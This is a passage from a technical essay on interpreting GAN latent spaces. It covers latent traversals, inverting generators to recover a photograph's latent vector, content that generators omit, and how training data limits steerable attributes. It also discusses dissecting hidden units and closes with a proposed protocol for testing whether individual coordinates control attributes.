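where $z_0$ is the starting vector and $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points along its other coordinates. At $\theta = 90$ degrees, all the length is in coordinate $i$. A Gaussian prior treats every direction alike, so this endpoint is as ordinary a latent vector as any other of the same length. In a path for zooming in, the endpoint was indeed a plausible close-up, whereas long straight paths ended in distorted images. But the other coordinates shrink to zero along the way, and whatever they control changes too. The path is useful for editing, but it no longer tests one coordinate by itself.

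### Finding a latent vector for a photograph

Every traversal described so far starts from a random latent vector. Describing a given photograph by its coordinates requires mapping the image to a vector, and an ordinary GAN has no encoder for this. (InfoGAN's $Q$ estimates the codes but not the noise.) The missing step is inversion, which the survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) defines as mapping an image back into the latent space of a trained GAN. Editing a real photograph usually begins with inversion.

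The simplest method is a search. It starts from a random $z$, compares $G(z)$ with the photograph $x$, adjusts $z$ to reduce the difference and repeats:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2$$

This can work on MNIST. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used a similar search on GANs with 100 latent coordinates. The reconstructed digits generally kept their identity and style. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average error per pixel was 0.027 with a uniform prior and 0.042 with a Gaussian one. An all-black image would have an error of about 0.13, because most of an MNIST image is black background. They also report that earlier methods, which trained an encoder alongside the GAN, often changed a digit's style or even turned it into another digit.

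Searches on other MNIST generators have been less successful. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019), the GAN had only 20 latent coordinates, yet gradient descent usually got stuck at a vector that was better than its neighbours but not the right one. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) shows similar failures on clean images. Both papers propose rival methods, so there was little reason to tune gradient descent. Still, a poor reconstruction may mean only that the search failed.

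A perfect reconstruction does not determine an image's coordinates either. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) recovers vectors by the same kind of search and acknowledges that the best solution may not be unique. Suppose that two coordinates affect only stroke thickness, which equals $3 + z_1 + z_2$ pixels. A digit with strokes 4 pixels thick could have $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, or $z_1 = -2$ and $z_2 = 3$. The digit therefore has no single value of $z_1$, even though a traversal of $z_1$ would show only the thickness changing.

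### Content that the generator leaves out

Some photographs have no matching latent vector. In a second paper on inversion, Creswell and Bharath (2018) reconstructed photographs of shoes, and the reconstruction of one red pair had no laces. Either the generator could not produce laces on those shoes or the search failed to find the right vector.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, separated these explanations. They first tested inversion on images that the generator had made, for which a perfect answer exists. With a 15-layer ProGAN, the simple search failed even on these. They therefore set the early layers aside and searched for features $r$ that the later layers, $G_f$, would turn into the target image. $G_f$ can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if $G_f$ cannot produce an image, neither can the generator. This search was more than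 99 per cent accurate on 100 generated images.

When the search was applied to real photographs of churches, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared. The generator left them out rather than drawing them badly. The search could still have missed a solution, particularly as it penalised features far from those a latent vector would produce, but its accuracy on generated images makes that a less likely explanation for the absence of whole people.

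Comparing the objects in generated and real images also reveals omissions. Bau and colleagues used a network that labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object to compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. People, cars and fences covered less of the generated church scenes than of the real ones. For bedrooms, they summarised the differences as a single distance, which was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for ProGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so even StyleGAN's omissions were larger than sampling error.

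A traversal of a generated church would not reveal that the generator leaves out people, because nothing in the grid looks wrong. Similarly, if a clothing generator never produced high heels, none of its coordinates would control heel height, and someone looking only at traversals could easily conclude that heel height was entangled with something else. Comparing generated images with real ones would distinguish a missing attribute from an entangled one.

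Searching through later layers cannot establish that the generator can produce an image from a latent vector, because a hidden layer can be set to values that no latent vector would give it. In *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019), changing a hidden layer directly gave close reconstructions of real photographs that no latent vector could produce.

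### How the training images limit an attribute

A generator may draw an attribute but be able to change it only a little. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied this by choosing an edit, such as zooming in or brightening, and learning a direction $w$ that reproduces it:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\,\|G(z + \alpha w) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\|^2\,\big]$$

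Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In BigGAN, one direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines, almost all of which are red in the training photographs. Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it only up to a point.

Jahanian and colleagues then measured, for each of 100 classes of object, how far a direction could shift a property and how much that property varied among the training photographs. With straight directions, the correlation between the two was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for size and 0.28 for horizontal position. Curved paths gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.60. Variation in the photographs matters, but with straight directions it accounts for only about 8 to 35 per cent of the differences between classes. The variation is also not an absolute limit, since StyleGAN could produce green faces.

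An experiment on MNIST is better evidence of cause, because Jahanian and colleagues changed the training images. They trained one GAN on ordinary digits and another on digits that they had also shifted, rotated or zoomed, then learned directions for these edits in both. In the ordinary GAN, strong edits made the digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another. In the GAN trained on edited digits, the digits kept their shape and came closer to the target. Training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further.

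MNIST digits are centred, so if an MNIST generator has no coordinate for position, the reason is that position doesn't vary in its training data. The data can also cause attributes to change together. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues point out that in many datasets, small objects appear anywhere in the frame but large ones are always in the middle. Zooming in then tends to centre the object as well. When two attributes change together in a traversal, it cannot show whether the coordinate mixes them or the training images never varied them separately.

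### Units inside the generator

People often take a failed traversal as evidence that a GAN has no separate variable for an attribute. But the variable may exist in a hidden layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes

$$h = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \cdots + z_{64}}{8},$$

and later layers use $h$ alone to set the thickness of the stroke. The generator then has an explicit thickness variable, yet raising any one coordinate by 1 changes it by only an eighth. All 64 traversals would show a slight change in thickness, mixed with whatever else the coordinate affects.

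Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for such variables in ProGANs trained on photographs of rooms and churches. Their units are feature maps, and the method has two parts:

1. Enlarge a unit's map to the size of the image, mark the places where it is strongly active, and compare them with the pixels that another network labels as, say, "tree". The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either covers.
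2. Force a set of units to zero, then to a high value, and measure how many tree pixels disappear and appear. The average difference is the causal effect of those units on trees.

In a GAN that generates living rooms, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched an object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The input determines which objects appear in the image, but few individual units matched objects until partway through the network.

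Setting 20 of the 512 units in one layer to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The effect also depended on context, since units that added a door to a building did not add one in the sky. Even a hidden unit with a clear meaning therefore does not control an object by itself. Many units can also match the same object, as 65 units in a single layer did for sofas.

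Many latent coordinates can affect the same attribute, even when it is the only one that varies in the training images. When Peebles and colleagues trained an ordinary ProGAN on images of a cube that varied only in its position along a line, all 12 coordinates affected the image by broadly similar amounts.

A coordinate might control thickness cleanly even if the generator computes thickness with hundreds of hidden units, none of which has a clear meaning. A traversal shows how the output changes with the input, but only measurements inside the network can show how the generator computes that output.

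The same caution about small samples applies to hidden units. People labelled one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most strongly, but the automatic method found that over 1,000 images it marked ceilings more often. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that seemed to cause visual flaws, the FID improved from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, they removed 20 random units and the FID was 43.17, which suggests that the improvement depended on which units they removed.

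### A protocol for a stronger test

The following test would address most of these gaps for a small GAN with a Gaussian prior. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Train 20 generators that differ only in their random seed, and keep them all.** This avoids selecting runs, as the InfoGAN paper did for its faces.
2. **Compare generated images with real ones.** For digits, use the measurements of Castro and colleagues.
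3. **Traverse every coordinate from −2 to 2, using the same 200 random starting vectors for each.** Testing them all avoids selecting variables, as Tan and colleagues did for G-GAN. With five values per row, 64 coordinates need 64,000 images per generator.
4. **Measure several attributes in every image, along with its class.** For garments, this means first defining attributes such as sleeve length. Measurement matters because viewers can do well on tasks about a coordinate without forming an idea of what it means.
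5. **Calculate a slope for each attribute in each row.** Divide it by the attribute's standard deviation across generated images, so that effects on thickness and slant are comparable. Report the average, the share of rows that go the other way, and the effects on all the other attributes.
6. **Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 19 random rotations of the axes.** Compare the best coordinate with the best direction in each rotation, since the best of 64 will look fairly good by chance. If the coordinates are nothing special, they have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 rotations.
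7. **Test the best coordinates again on new starting vectors, and in pairs.** New vectors guard against a lucky choice in the earlier steps, and pairs reveal interactions.
8. **Report how many of the 20 generators have a coordinate that passes, for each attribute.**
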